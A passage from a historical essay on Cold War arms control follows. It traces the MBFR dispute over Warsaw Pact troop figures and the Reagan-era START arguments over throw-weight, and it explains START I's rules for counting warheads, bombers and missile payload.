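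The starting numbers mattered less under the Pact's original plan. A cut of 17 per cent meant 164,000 men by NATO's estimate and 137,000 by the Pact's, a difference of only 27,000. In June 1978 the Pact agreed to the common ceiling of 700,000, but only if NATO accepted the Pact's figures. By those figures the two alliances would have made almost equal cuts.

NATO could not set a ceiling and ignore the starting numbers, because it could not reliably count the troops who remained. Satellites had made such counts possible for missile silos, but not for soldiers. According to Hill's paper, the United States would be able to use observers and inspections to confirm with high confidence that large Soviet units had withdrawn, but it might not promptly notice several tens of thousands of extra men. NATO could therefore best estimate the final number by subtracting the troops it saw leave from an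 agreed starting number.

More data did not settle the dispute over the size of Warsaw Pact forces. In March 1978 both sides broke their totals down further, which showed that NATO's estimates and the Pact's own figures differed most for Soviet and Polish forces. New figures for January 1980 left a gap of about 150,000 ground troops. NATO asked for figures by division, though it could not promise that they would resolve the dispute, and the Pact accused it of using the disagreement to gather intelligence.

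### Attempts to proceed without agreed figures

NATO first tried to narrow the problem by proposing, in December 1979, an initial withdrawal of 13,000 American and 30,000 Soviet troops, which required agreed figures only for those two countries' ground forces. The Pact offered to withdraw 20,000, arguing that the Soviet Union had just withdrawn another 20,000 on its own. The Pact later proposed freezing both alliances at the levels already declared, but NATO did not accept the Pact's declared figures.

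In June 1983 the Pact offered some on-site inspection, and NATO governments began to consider postponing the argument over figures. West Germany wanted the superpowers to make their first cuts, and inspectors to help establish the remaining numbers before anyone else cut. Britain suggested larger first cuts, of 25,000 American and 60,000 Soviet troops, and using Western estimates to set ceilings on the forces that remained.

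Hill thought inspections before any cuts might help. Random visits to units could support Western estimates, or the Pact might quietly remove troops beforehand to make its own figures true. But Hill did not expect inspectors to produce a full count. Even with every measure NATO wanted, analysts would have low confidence in their estimates of non-combat troops, who made up about a quarter of the Pact's ground forces. NATO estimated that there were some 240,000 of these troops, more than the entire gap. Hill also warned that if the first cuts came before agreement on figures and the later stages failed, it might be politically impossible to send the withdrawn American troops back.

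On 5 December 1985 NATO dropped its demand that the two sides agree on troop figures before signing a treaty. It proposed a first Soviet withdrawal of 11,500 men, about a sixth of what it had asked for in 1973, and said that inspections and exchanges of information could establish the remaining numbers afterwards. Linam, in the Heritage Foundation paper, called this perhaps NATO's most damaging concession. He argued that NATO had given up hope of making the Pact cut more, and that the Soviet side had accepted the concession and then started bargaining down the inspections. His objection is strong because the offer relied on inspectors to establish what intelligence agencies could not in twelve years, although insisting on agreed figures had not produced any cuts either.

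### Whether soldiers were worth limiting

Some critics thought that the danger came from weapons, so even perfect troop figures would not have satisfied them. Bowman compared the forces in place across Europe and found that the Pact led by about 1.5 to 1 in men but almost 3 to 1 in conventional weapons. Between 1965 and 1980 the Pact increased its weapons by about 64 per cent and its troops by 15 per cent. NATO added 22 per cent more weapons while its troops fell by 3 per cent. A manpower ceiling would have left both sides free to keep adding weapons. The British defence secretary estimated in parliament that the Pact had added about 1,000 tanks in the area since the talks began (Hansard, 1978).

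Soldiers are also easy to move. Bowman notes that Soviet troops rotating through East Germany had once taken several weeks by rail but now took days by air, and that observers struggled to tell whether the returning aircraft carried the men who were due to leave. Tanks are easier to spot, but estimates of them changed too. CIA and DIA (1974) raised their count of Pact tanks in the area by 3 per cent, from 15,500 to 16,000, whereas the agencies had raised their estimate of air force personnel by 80 per cent.

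Critics feared that equal troop numbers might leave NATO worse off. NATO had to defend a front of more than 700 kilometres with few reserves, while the Pact could choose where to attack and reinforce from the Soviet Union. Bowman thought NATO needed to add trained soldiers rather than cut them.

Negotiators kept manpower as the unit partly because the alternatives were difficult. They would have had to decide which tanks and aircraft were comparable, agree on new starting figures, and allow for new weapons that did not fit the old categories. NATO also had reason to avoid cutting its own equipment, since American tanks would take much longer to return to Europe than American soldiers. By the mid-1980s Western negotiators felt they had come too far with manpower to start again. Linam cites Henry Kissinger's memoirs as a tacit admission that force reductions had never been the real objective.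 If the aim was to prevent the Senate from bringing troops home, manpower was a sensible unit, whatever its military value.

In June 1986 the Pact proposed negotiations covering Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals, including Soviet territory that MBFR had left out. Its leaders were also losing confidence that they could hide the size of their forces. *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988) records that in July 1988 the Soviet defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, told his colleagues that any figures they published must be exact. He said the West already knew their forces to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks, and would accuse them of lying if they declared too few. This suggests he did not think Western intelligence had overestimated the Pact by anything like 157,000 men, although he was speaking twelve years later and about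 the whole alliance. He also credited the West with far more precision than American analysts had claimed in 1983.

The Vienna talks ended in 1989 without a treaty. By then the two alliances had published rival figures for their equipment, and they turned to negotiations that would count tanks, artillery and aircraft.

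## 1981–1987: The dispute over limiting throw-weight

President Reagan took office in January 1981 convinced that SALT had limited the wrong things. He called SALT II "fatally flawed", partly because it counted launchers instead of warheads or throw-weight (Kartchner, 1988, *Soviet Policy Toward Strategic Arms Reductions, 1982-1987*). Rowny, a retired general who became Reagan's chief negotiator, later compared limiting launchers to limiting rifle barrels but not bullets. The administration named its own negotiations the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START). Before they opened in June 1982, officials had to agree on a new unit of account, and they split much as Schlesinger and Kissinger had in the 1970s.

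### Choosing a unit in the spring of 1982

The Senior Interagency Group met on 15 April to discuss "START: Units of Account" (*SIG Meeting Summary of Conclusions*, 1982). The officials decided that their discussion paper was too technical for the National Security Council and ordered a four-page version.

Reagan heard the arguments six days later. The *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's series of historical documents, record that Richard Burt of the State Department offered six possible units: missile warheads, launchers, missile throw-weight, warhead weight, bombers and bomber weapons. He also showed how the two sides compared:

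| Unit | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed missile warheads | 7,500 | 7,100 |
| Missile warheads under SALT counting rules | 8,800 | 9,500 |
| Delivery vehicles | 2,763 | 1,944 |
| Missile throw-weight, million kg | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Bombers, including Backfire | 415 | 347 |

The Soviet Union led the United States in throw-weight by 2.7 to 1, a far larger lead than in any other unit. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, called throw-weight "the overall measure of effectiveness" and wanted the Soviet Union to come down to the American level. Eugene Rostow, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), preferred to limit the weight of the warheads themselves. The State Department wanted a ceiling of 1,500 launchers, with cuts in heavy missiles and ICBM warheads. When Reagan asked whether warheads were too hard to verify, Secretary of State Haig answered that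 throw-weight and accuracy would be the hardest to verify.

They compromised by putting throw-weight off. Reagan announced the proposal in a speech on 9 May, and the White House's *U.S. Approach to START Negotiations* (1982), a secret directive, set out two phases. In the first, each side would reduce to 850 missiles with 5,000 warheads, no more than 2,500 of them on ICBMs. In the second, both would reduce throw-weight to an equal total below the current American one. Wrenn gives the administration's figures for the cuts:

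| Ceiling | United States cuts | Soviet Union cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 missile warheads | 2,452 | 2,400 |
| 2,500 ICBM warheads | none | 3,000 |
| 850 missiles | 746 | 1,498 |
| About 4 million pounds of throw-weight | none | about 7 million of 11 million pounds |

The overall warhead ceiling looks even-handed, but the ICBM sublimit within it seems to favor the United States. The Soviet Union would have had to remove 3,000 warheads from its ICBMs, 600 more than the overall ceiling required, and it could have replaced those 600 only at sea. The United States could have taken its whole cut from submarines. Critics added that the American cuts would fall on older weapons already due to retire within several years. The administration replied that it was targeting the most dangerous weapons, and that Soviet negotiators could look after their own interests.

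The first phase would not have made American silos safer. Wrenn reports that the Soviet Union could aim about four warheads at each silo in 1982. Because the United States would also have scrapped missiles, that number could have risen to six or even twelve, depending on which missiles each side kept.

### Direct and indirect limits

A direct limit on throw-weight caps the combined payload of all a country's missiles, in kilograms. An indirect limit caps something easier to count, such as the number of large missiles, and relies on that to reduce the total payload. Under the 1982 directive, American negotiators were not to demand a direct limit in the first phase, but they had a secret goal of using indirect limits to bring Soviet throw-weight below 2.5 million kg, about half its existing level.

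According to Time's *At the other Geneva arms talks, the U.S. digs in*, the American position hardened that autumn, largely at the Pentagon's urging. The United States now wanted to limit each side to 210 medium and heavy ICBMs, of which at most 110 could be heavy. This meant cutting the Soviet SS-18 and SS-19 forces by about two thirds. Rowny told the magazine that he was asking the Soviet Union to "pay now and buy later". The Soviets would give up their best missiles at once, and in return the United States would deploy fewer new ones later in the decade.

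If an SS-18 could carry about 6,800 kg and an SS-19 about 2,950 kg, 110 SS-18s and 100 SS-19s would have had a combined throw-weight of about 1.04 million kg. To keep the total below 2.5 million kg, the other 640 missiles allowed under the ceiling of 850 could have averaged no more than about 2,300 kg each. Satellites could count the large missiles' silos, but the caps did not stop the smaller missiles from growing. The SS-19 had undermined the launcher freeze of 1972 through the same kind of growth.

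### The interagency paper of January 1983

Soviet negotiators complained that the American offer was incomplete because it left out cruise missiles and bomber weapons. Rowny wanted to respond with an outline covering both phases, which raised the question of whether to merge them and demand a direct ceiling on throw-weight immediately. In *NSC Meeting on START*, William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, sent the president an interagency paper with the case for each course. No agency disputed the eventual goal of equal throw-weight below the American level.

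Those who wanted to merge the phases proposed a direct ceiling on throw-weight of about 1.8 million kg. They called throw-weight the "sole unit of account" that reflected how the Soviet Union could adapt its missiles to threaten closely spaced basing. Closely spaced basing was a plan to put the new MX missiles in silos so close together that the first Soviet warheads to explode would destroy the ones arriving after them. The paper does not describe the adaptation, but a large missile could, for example, carry a few very powerful warheads instead of ten ordinary ones, which would count as a reduction under a ceiling on warheads.

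They also had a bargaining argument. The Soviet Union badly wanted limits on American cruise missiles, and if the United States began discussing those while leaving throw-weight for a later phase, it would have nothing left to trade. They thought the United States had made this mistake in 1972, when it accepted limits on missile defences before securing adequate limits on Soviet missiles.

The opposing officials argued that throw-weight was becoming less important because missiles were more accurate and warheads were more powerful for their weight. They pointed out that nobody thought the Soviet Union was two and a half times as strong as the United States. Throw-weight was also harder to define, count and verify than missiles or warheads, and few people outside the field understood it. A demand that the Soviet Union cut its throw-weight by 65 per cent while the United States cut little or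 nothing would look "non-negotiable" to critics in America and Europe. The first-phase limits would halve Soviet throw-weight without such a demand.

Supporters of a direct limit answered the charge that it was one-sided by pointing out that the United States was already asking the Soviet Union to cut its ICBM warheads by 58 per cent, its missiles by 64 per cent and its heavy ICBMs by 65 per cent. This was a fair reply to officials who had endorsed those demands, but it would hardly have reassured a Soviet negotiator.

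The paper's table records three votes for combining the phases and two for keeping them separate. The three were the Defense Department, ACDA and Rowny, and the two were the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Clark's covering memorandum names only Defense, Rowny and State, but *The Two-Phased U.S. START Proposal*, Howe's State Department memorandum of March 1983, gives the positions of ACDA and the Joint Chiefs. Wrenn had reported that in 1982 the Joint Chiefs favoured throw-weight as the unit. If so, they were no longer in a hurry to negotiate it, partly because decisions on the MX and sea-launched cruise missiles were still pending.

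Reagan kept the phases. Clark's *Decisions Needed Concerning the START Basic Elements Paper* records that Reagan approved a throw-weight ceiling below 1.9 million kg as a goal for the second phase and let the delegation discuss second-phase subjects but not negotiate them. The Americans would discuss cruise missiles only to the extent, and in the detail, that the Soviet side would discuss direct limits on throw-weight.

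### Could anyone have checked it?

Wrenn had reported a criticism in 1982 that applied to both sides of this argument: START was moving from limits on silos to limits on missiles, warheads and payload, which were all harder to see. The administration replied that verification was relatively incidental so early in the talks, and that it would insist on some inspections.

By January 1983, all the agencies recommended the same counting rule, although some of them called throw-weight hard to define and count. An existing type of missile would count at the largest throw-weight it had shown in any flight test. Since a government could test a new missile with a light load to lower its count, analysts would also estimate how much a new type could carry over a standard distance, and use the larger of the tested and estimated figures. The agencies expected this rule, with some additional restrictions,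 to keep the error below 10 per cent.

A 10 per cent error under a ceiling of 1.8 million kg is 180,000 kg, enough for about 200 of the one-megaton warheads in Nitze's 1976 calculation. That is a serious number of warheads, but 180,000 kg is small compared with the existing Soviet lead of 3.2 million kg. The Defense Department could reasonably argue that even an imprecise limit on throw-weight would remove most of that lead.

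The estimate assumed, however, that the United States could collect the necessary test data despite sporadic Soviet testing and encryption. Lowenthal had concluded that negotiators would have to deal with encryption in the first phase to have the data ready for the second. The State Department therefore could not put off the hardest part of verifying throw-weight by postponing limits on it.

The State Department's indirect caps did better on this test than either side's case for a direct ceiling. An observer could check them by recognizing the largest types of missile and counting their silos. The criticism applied more strongly to the ceiling on deployed warheads, since nobody could count the warheads inside a closed missile.

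The argument from accuracy was sound for a single warhead but incomplete for a whole force. If a smaller warhead can destroy a silo, a large missile can carry more of them. A later American paper, Clark's *NSC Meeting on Build Down*, explained that under equal warhead ceilings, the side with more throw-weight could fit larger warheads or, in a breakout, add more. Better accuracy made spare payload less useful for carrying larger warheads but more useful for adding extra ones.

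### The Soviet case

Leonid Brezhnev called the American proposal "absolutely unilateral in nature". His successor, Yuri Andropov, told a West German magazine in 1983 that most Soviet nuclear weapons were on land because the Soviet Union was a land power, while the United States was a sea power. By this argument, a treaty aimed at land-based missiles would force the Soviet Union to rebuild its forces along American lines. Soviet officials also accused Washington of trying to change the rules to make up for its own decision two decades earlier to build the small Minuteman missile.

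The Soviets objected just as strongly to what the proposal left out. Kartchner quotes Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, complaining in 1985 that Americans called Soviet ICBMs destabilizing but treated their own submarine missiles, and bombers with 20 to 28 cruise missiles each, as stabilizing. Soviet writers claimed that the American position would allow 8,000 cruise missiles on bombers. The administration's paper of September 1983 gives the same theoretical figure, although American plans called for less than half as many. In April 1982 General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had shown Reagan a chart projecting that the total number of American warheads would rise even if both sides fully carried out the agencies' START proposals, because the United States would add weapons to its bombers and submarines.

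Akhromeyev rejected throw-weight as the basis for comparing the two forces, arguing that accuracy mattered more. He said that doubling a warhead's accuracy was equivalent to increasing its yield eightfold, which the K factor also implies. The State Department had secretly made much the same argument to Reagan two years earlier.

The Soviet alternative was at first to keep SALT II's four ceilings but lower them. In July 1983 Soviet negotiators proposed cuts of between 9 and 20 per cent, for example from 2,250 delivery vehicles to 1,800 and from 820 MIRVed ICBMs to 680. At ten warheads each, those 680 missiles could have carried 6,800 warheads, well above the 5,500 then on Soviet ICBMs. The Soviet Union could therefore have continued expanding its forces instead of rebuilding them, as the American proposal would have required.

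In September 1985 the Soviet Union switched to its own unit, nuclear "charges", which included missile warheads, cruise missiles, and the bombs and short-range missiles on bombers. It proposed limiting each side to 6,000, half of what Soviet officials said the United States had. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Seek 50% Nuclear Arms Cut* reported that the version first handed to Reagan lacked a limit on the share of charges in any one kind of weapon, which his officials considered vital. The detailed proposal set that limit at 60 per cent, or 3,600 charges on ICBMs.

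Limiting the total number of nuclear charges addressed the Soviet objection that the United States was singling out ICBMs and not counting its own bomber weapons. But the Soviet proposal also counted American medium-range weapons that could reach Soviet territory, but not the Soviet ones aimed at Western Europe.

The ceiling on charges would have limited throw-weight indirectly, as the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* suggested, but only loosely. The Soviet Union could have kept all 308 SS-18s, because their 3,080 warheads fitted within the 3,600 allowed on ICBMs. By the rough figure used above, those missiles alone had a throw-weight of about 2.1 million kg, more than that of the entire American missile force.

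### From American levels to half the Soviet level

The United States had begun to change its position in the summer of 1983, under pressure from Congress and after a report by the President's Commission on Strategic Forces. It merged the two phases of its proposal, as the Defense Department had wanted in January, but no longer insisted on reducing throw-weight to the American level. It offered to drop the sublimits of 2,500 ICBM warheads, 210 medium and heavy missiles, and 110 heavy missiles if the Soviet Union preferred a direct limit on throw-weight. It also proposed limits of 400 bombers and 20 cruise missiles per bomber.

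That autumn Reagan added a "build-down", a plan members of Congress had promoted to reduce warheads every year. His advisers' version would have started both sides at 8,800 missile warheads and removed about 440 a year until each had 5,000. The starting figure came from SALT's type rules. The United States had deployed only 7,300, so it would have received credit for eliminating 1,500 warheads that were not on its missiles. The Soviet Union rejected the idea as propaganda and left the talks at the end of the year, when new American missiles began to arrive in Europe.

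Negotiations resumed in 1985, now linked to talks on space weapons. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan asked to reduce throw-weight to 50 per cent of the Soviet level rather than to the American level, according to a *Memorandum of Conversation* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*. He also welcomed a Soviet offer to cut heavy missiles considerably.

That night Akhromeyev proposed reducing each side to 6,000 warheads. Rowny recalls that the Americans could agree only if the total did not include every bomb on every bomber, and that Akhromeyev surprised him by suggesting a solution. A bomber carrying only bombs and short-range missiles would count as one warhead, however many weapons it held, while long-range cruise missiles would count towards the 6,000. This limited the American weapons that most worried the Soviet Union while leaving most American bomber weapons out of the count.

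In May 1987, the Soviet Union still rejected a direct limit on throw-weight. At the Washington summit that December, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed on ceilings of 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads, with a sublimit of 154 heavy missiles carrying 1,540 warheads. They expected these limits to indirectly halve throw-weight. Scrapping 154 SS-18s would remove about 1 million kg, roughly two fifths of the required cut, and the other ceilings would have to produce the rest.

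Kartchner thought the summit statement left unclear whose existing level the two leaders meant. Half the American level would have been about 0.9 million kg, far below anything either government had proposed, so the leaders presumably meant the Soviet level, as Reagan had at Reykjavik. Half of that was between 2.5 and 2.8 million kg, depending on the estimate of Soviet forces. The United States had therefore obtained roughly what its secret 1982 directive had sought from the first phase, but not the equal ceiling below its own level that it had wanted from the second. The negotiators still had to turn the agreement into a binding ceiling.

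American concessions partly explain why the Soviet Union changed its position. Once the United States accepted a higher total and included cruise missiles, the Soviet Union no longer had to give up two thirds of its throw-weight while the weapons it feared went uncounted. Howe had predicted such a trade in March 1983: the United States would include air-launched cruise missiles in the first phase in return for tight indirect limits on throw-weight.

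Kartchner offers another reason, which applies particularly to the heavy missiles. The new American MX and Trident II missiles would be accurate enough to threaten Soviet silos, so keeping ten warheads on each SS-18 was becoming riskier. The Soviet Union had begun deploying the road-mobile SS-25 and had reason to shift warheads from silos to mobile launchers even without a treaty. Kartchner also suspected that the United States had made undisclosed concessions.

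Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme announced in 1983 to develop defences against missiles, probably affected the timing of Soviet interest in deep cuts, which grew after Congress began to fund the programme. In 1985 and again at Reykjavik, the Soviet Union made the cuts conditional on restrictions on the programme, although a country that fears missile defences might instead want more missiles to overwhelm them. In December 1987 the two sides agreed not to withdraw from the 1972 treaty on missile defences for a period whose length they had yet to settle.

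## 1987–1991: How START I counted launchers, warheads and throw-weight together

START I, which President George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in Moscow on 31 July 1991, limited launchers, warheads and throw-weight together, each with its own ceiling and counting rules. Officials had argued over these units since 1982. The draft treaty grew from 59 pages that year to more than 600 by the last session of the talks, which the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* describes. According to a talk from about 1993 in the Naval Submarine League's archive, the United States wanted complex counting rules to capture "real military capability".

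### Who had to cut

The two governments exchanged data on their forces as of September 1990, counted by the treaty's rules. The Federation of American Scientists has published the totals, from which the cuts follow:

| Ceiling | Limit | US total | Soviet total | US cut | Soviet cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 1,600 | 2,246 | 2,500 | 646 | 900 |
| All warheads | 6,000 | 10,563 | 10,271 | 4,563 | 4,271 |
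| Warheads on ballistic missiles | 4,900 | 8,210 | 9,416 | 3,310 | 4,516 |
| Warheads on heavy ICBMs | 1,540 | 0 | 3,080 | none | 1,540 |
| Warheads on mobile ICBMs | 1,100 | 0 | 618 | none | none |
| Missile throw-weight, tonnes | 3,600 | 2,361 | 6,626 | none | 3,026 |

START I required almost the same cut in warheads from both sides, 43 per cent for the United States and 42 per cent for the Soviet Union. Its throw-weight ceiling required cuts only from the Soviet Union, which had 2.8 times the American total and had to give up 46 per cent of its own. The United States could have added more than 1,200 tonnes of throw-weight and stayed within the ceiling.

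The warhead ceilings also affected the two countries differently. If each country had 4,900 missile warheads and kept its existing bombers, the Soviet Union would have had 5,755 warheads, leaving room for 245 more on bombers under the overall limit of 6,000. The United States would have had 7,253, so it had to cut another 1,253 from its missiles or bombers.

Reagan and Gorbachev had expected to halve Soviet throw-weight. The final ceiling of 3,600 tonnes was 54 per cent of the declared Soviet total, but that total was higher than earlier estimates. *In Nuclear Arms Talks, Go Slow on START* (Holmes, 1989) put Soviet throw-weight at around 12 million pounds, or 5,400 tonnes, and the ceiling was two thirds of that. New missiles may explain part of the increase, and the treaty's rule of counting each missile type at the heaviest load it had carried in a test probably explains some of the rest.

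Both sides had seven years to comply, with interim ceilings on delivery vehicles and warheads but not on throw-weight. The Soviet Union separately promised to eliminate at least 22 heavy missile launchers a year, enough to reach the required 154 in seven years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the US government's commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*.

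Some weapons stayed outside the ceilings. The United States refused to include sea-launched cruise missiles in the treaty, partly because it thought limits on them would be impossible to verify. Each side instead declared that it would deploy no more than 880 long-range nuclear missiles of this type, which was more than the United States had or planned to have. The Soviet Union promised to keep no more than 500 Backfire bombers and not to give them intercontinental range. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty* describes these promises as politically but not legally binding.

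### How many warheads a missile counts for

Under START I, each missile counted for the number of warheads that the treaty attributed to its type. The two governments wrote these numbers into the treaty's data, and for the four ICBMs that SALT II had capped, the numbers matched the caps. This was better for the United States than counting the most warheads ever tested on each type, since its Minuteman III and Poseidon missiles had carried more in tests than their attributed numbers. In return, neither side could test or deploy a missile with more warheads than its attributed number. The Washington Post's *START Treaty Will impose First Numerical Limits on Warheads* (1990) reported that inspectors would be able to check for extra warheads on the American Trident II and the Soviet SS-N-23, submarine missiles that counted for fewer warheads than they had carried in tests.

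The negotiators could not agree on numbers for missiles that did not exist yet, so they went back to testing. A new type would count for the largest number of reentry vehicles it had carried in any flight test, including rehearsed releases, as under SALT II. That left an obvious way to cheat, which was to test a large missile with two or three warheads and add the others in a crisis. The treaty therefore set a minimum based on throw-weight:

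minimum warheads = 40% of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on that type, rounded down

The official commentary gives the example of a missile with 1,100 kg of throw-weight and a 100 kg reentry vehicle. Forty per cent of the throw-weight is 440 kg, enough for 4.4 such vehicles, so the missile counts as carrying at least four warheads even if it has never carried more than one. Modern missiles use about half their throw-weight for reentry vehicles and the rest for the bus, its fuel and its guidance. The Soviet Union insisted on 40 per cent because some of its designs were less efficient.

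A government could also lower its count by removing warheads from existing missiles, a practice called downloading. Each side could subtract up to 1,250 warheads this way at any one time. The Soviet Union had already used most of its allowance on the SS-N-18, a submarine missile. The number of warheads attributed to each SS-N-18 fell from seven to three, which lowered the Soviet count by 896 across the 224 deployed.

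Rowny worried about downloading and complained that the Soviet Union wanted the lower count while keeping the surplus warheads to put back in a crisis. In December 1990 the Soviet foreign minister answered part of this complaint by giving written assurance that his government had destroyed all the seven-warhead front ends. For later cases, a party that took more than two warheads off a missile had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a smaller one. This would slow reloading, but the removed warheads could still go into storage.

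### Bombers at a discount

START I counted bombers as carrying far fewer warheads than they could. An American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although the treaty let it carry up to twenty of the missiles. A Soviet one counted as eight and was allowed up to sixteen. A bomber with only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, as Akhromeyev had suggested at Reykjavik.

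Suppose the United States kept 150 B-52s, each with the full twenty cruise missiles, and the 95 B-1s it had in 1990, each with the 24 weapons that The Washington Post gave as its maximum load:

| | Aircraft | Weapons aboard | Treaty count |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-52s with cruise missiles | 150 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| B-1s with bombs and short-range missiles | 95 | 2,280 | 95 |
| Together | 245 | 5,280 | 1,595 |

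The United States could add 4,405 missile warheads to this force before reaching the ceiling of 6,000. It would then legally have 9,685 weapons ready for use.

This is an upper limit. Many B-52s could carry only twelve cruise missiles, and The Washington Post noted that the Air Force had a limited ability to refuel very heavy aircraft on the way to their targets. Even so, the newspaper called the rule "deliberate undercounting" and expected it to allow thousands of new American bombs and missiles.

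The discount for cruise missiles was a compromise. Holmes reports that the United States wanted to count each bomber with cruise missiles as ten warheads, while the Soviet Union wanted to count the most it could carry. The treaty used the American method for the first 150 American bombers and the Soviet method for any beyond that. In the American data for 1990, 189 B-52s with cruise missiles were counted as 1,968 warheads, which equals 150 bombers at ten each plus 39 at twelve.

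The Soviet Union got its own discount on up to 180 bombers, so the two sides could leave nearly equal numbers of cruise missiles uncounted, 1,500 for the United States and 1,440 for the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union had only 99 such bombers in 1990, so it could not then use its full discount. The one-warhead rule was even more lopsided, because it applied to 385 American bombers and 63 Soviet ones.

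The Soviet Union nevertheless had reasons to accept. The American proposal of 1982 had left cruise missiles out of the first phase, and now at least half of them would count. Both governments could also defend a discount because bombers are too slow for a surprise attack. A bomber that drops bombs must also get through air defences to reach its target, which presumably explains why it counted for much less than one that could launch cruise missiles from a distance.

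### Weighing a payload in flight

A missile's throw-weight can't simply be weighed, because the same rocket can carry a heavier load over a shorter distance. The rules for calculating it are in a separate document, the State Department's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight*, which counts every missile of a type at "the greatest throw-weight demonstrated in flight tests" of that type. A side's total is this figure multiplied by the number of deployed missiles of each type, added up across all types.

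To guard against tests with light loads, the protocol set a minimum throw-weight for new missile types, much as American agencies had recommended in January 1983. The minimum was the heaviest load that an ICBM could carry 11,000 km or a submarine missile could carry 9,500 km. The missile's owner used its own methods to calculate this, but had to assume full fuel tanks at launch, almost no fuel left at the end, and a round Earth that does not rotate. These assumptions made the results comparable and prevented the owner from lowering the figure by basing it on partly filled tanks.

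The Soviet Union had the opposite worry, that early tests might overstate a missile's throw-weight. Soviet engineers loaded their first test missiles with extra measuring equipment and flew them over shorter distances. Under the protocol, any of the first seven tests of a new type therefore counted only if its throw-weight exceeded the highest figure from later tests by more than 20 per cent or 250 kg, whichever was less. If the highest later figure was 2,000 kg, an early test would count only if it exceeded 2,250 kg.

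The negotiators also had to decide which parts of a missile counted as payload. A long-range missile has several stages, rocket sections that burn in turn and drop away. For most missiles, throw-weight was the weight of everything that separated from the last stage, excluding the fuel that stage burned and the missile's protective nose cover. The Soviet Union insisted on excluding the nose cover.

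The START I throw-weight protocol counted everything that separated from a missile after it came within 1,000 metres per second of its final speed. For a missile whose last engine shut down at 7,000 metres per second, the count therefore began at 6,000. If it had begun only at shutdown, a government could have loaded a tonne of ballast, released it a moment earlier, and learned how the missile performed with the extra weight without raising its official throw-weight. In a crisis, it could then have replaced the ballast with warheads and skipped most of the testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-weight Protocol* explains that ballast released before the count began would not show how the missile handled a heavier load over a useful distance.

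START I allowed the throw-weight of a missile type already in service to rise by up to 21 per cent above its starting figure, except for the SS-18, which was allowed no increase.

Each side was to check the other's figures by national technical means. Encryption had been the biggest obstacle to this in the early 1980s, and START I banned it in missile tests with a few exceptions. Each side also had to give the other recordings of its telemetry, with enough explanation to determine the missile's acceleration and when each part separated. An analyst who knows an engine's thrust can calculate the missile's mass from its acceleration. In the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, Rowny lists the Soviet refusal to exchange this data among the main obstacles remaining in the last weeks of the talks.

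### The quarrel over the SS-N-23

The protocol contained a second method for missiles that have no separate bus and release their warheads from the last stage. For these, throw-weight also included the last stage and any fuel left in it when it released the first warhead. The Americans believed that only the Soviet SS-N-23 worked this way and that both sides had written the method for it.

Near the end of the talks, after the two sides had largely agreed on the wording, the Soviet negotiators announced that the SS-N-23 dropped its last rocket engine before releasing any warheads. They said this made the engine the last stage and everything still flying a bus. The Americans replied that the discarded part was little more than a nozzle and a combustion chamber, which did not meet the treaty's definition of a stage. The Soviet reading produced a lower throw-weight, 2,800 kg.

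The United States accepted that figure as part of the final bargain on throw-weight, so the method written for a single missile no longer applied to any. At the closing session on 29 July 1991, the United States declared that it still thought the Soviet description was wrong and might contest the same argument for any future missile of similar design. The Soviet delegation declared that it would have no grounds to do so.

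The Soviet Union had 112 SS-N-23 missiles, so even if the American method had added a full tonne to each, total throw-weight would have risen by only 112 tonnes, about 3 per cent of the ceiling. The precedent mattered more, because a designer who copied the missile could keep the weight of a last stage out of the count by discarding its engine. The protocol also favoured the missile's owner, whose figure would stand in any later dispute until a joint commission settled it.

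### When an old missile becomes a new one

START I also used throw-weight to help decide whether a modified missile was a new type. This affected the warhead count, because the number attributed to an existing type could never rise and could fall only within the downloading limits, while a new type received a new number. If a few small changes had been enough to make a missile "new", a government could have escaped both restrictions.

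START I counted a missile as a new type only if it differed substantially from every earlier type. A different number of stages was enough, as was a switch between solid and liquid fuel, a 10 per cent change in length or launch weight, or a 5 per cent change in the diameter of the first stage. A missile also qualified if its throw-weight rose by at least 21 per cent and the length of its first stage changed by at least 5 per cent. Because the length had to change too, a government could not create a new type just by testing an old missile with a heavier load.

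According to Rowny's memoir, the Soviet Union at first refused to include throw-weight in the definition, and this became the last open issue in the treaty. Bush and Gorbachev settled it in July 1991, over lunch after an economic summit in London. The Soviet side accepted throw-weight as a criterion, and the threshold became 21 per cent. Rowny thought Bush had been too eager, because Bush had already told Gorbachev what the United States would settle for on each major issue.

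A new type of missile normally had to show its extra throw-weight over 11,000 km, or over 10,000 km if it could not fly that far. But any successor claiming an increase over the Soviet SS-25 had to prove it at the full 11,000 km. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements* explains that the SS-25 had already carried its heaviest test load more than 10,000 km. The same rocket could carry more over exactly 10,000 km, so part of the required 21 per cent increase would have come from the shorter flight.

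### What the throw-weight ceiling added

At the 1990 Soviet average of about 704 kg of throw-weight per missile warhead, the warhead ceiling alone would have brought Soviet throw-weight below the 3,600-tonne limit, since 4,900 warheads come to about 3,450 tonnes. The launcher ceiling was much looser. If all 1,600 delivery vehicles had been missiles of average Soviet size, their total throw-weight would have been about 4,500 tonnes.

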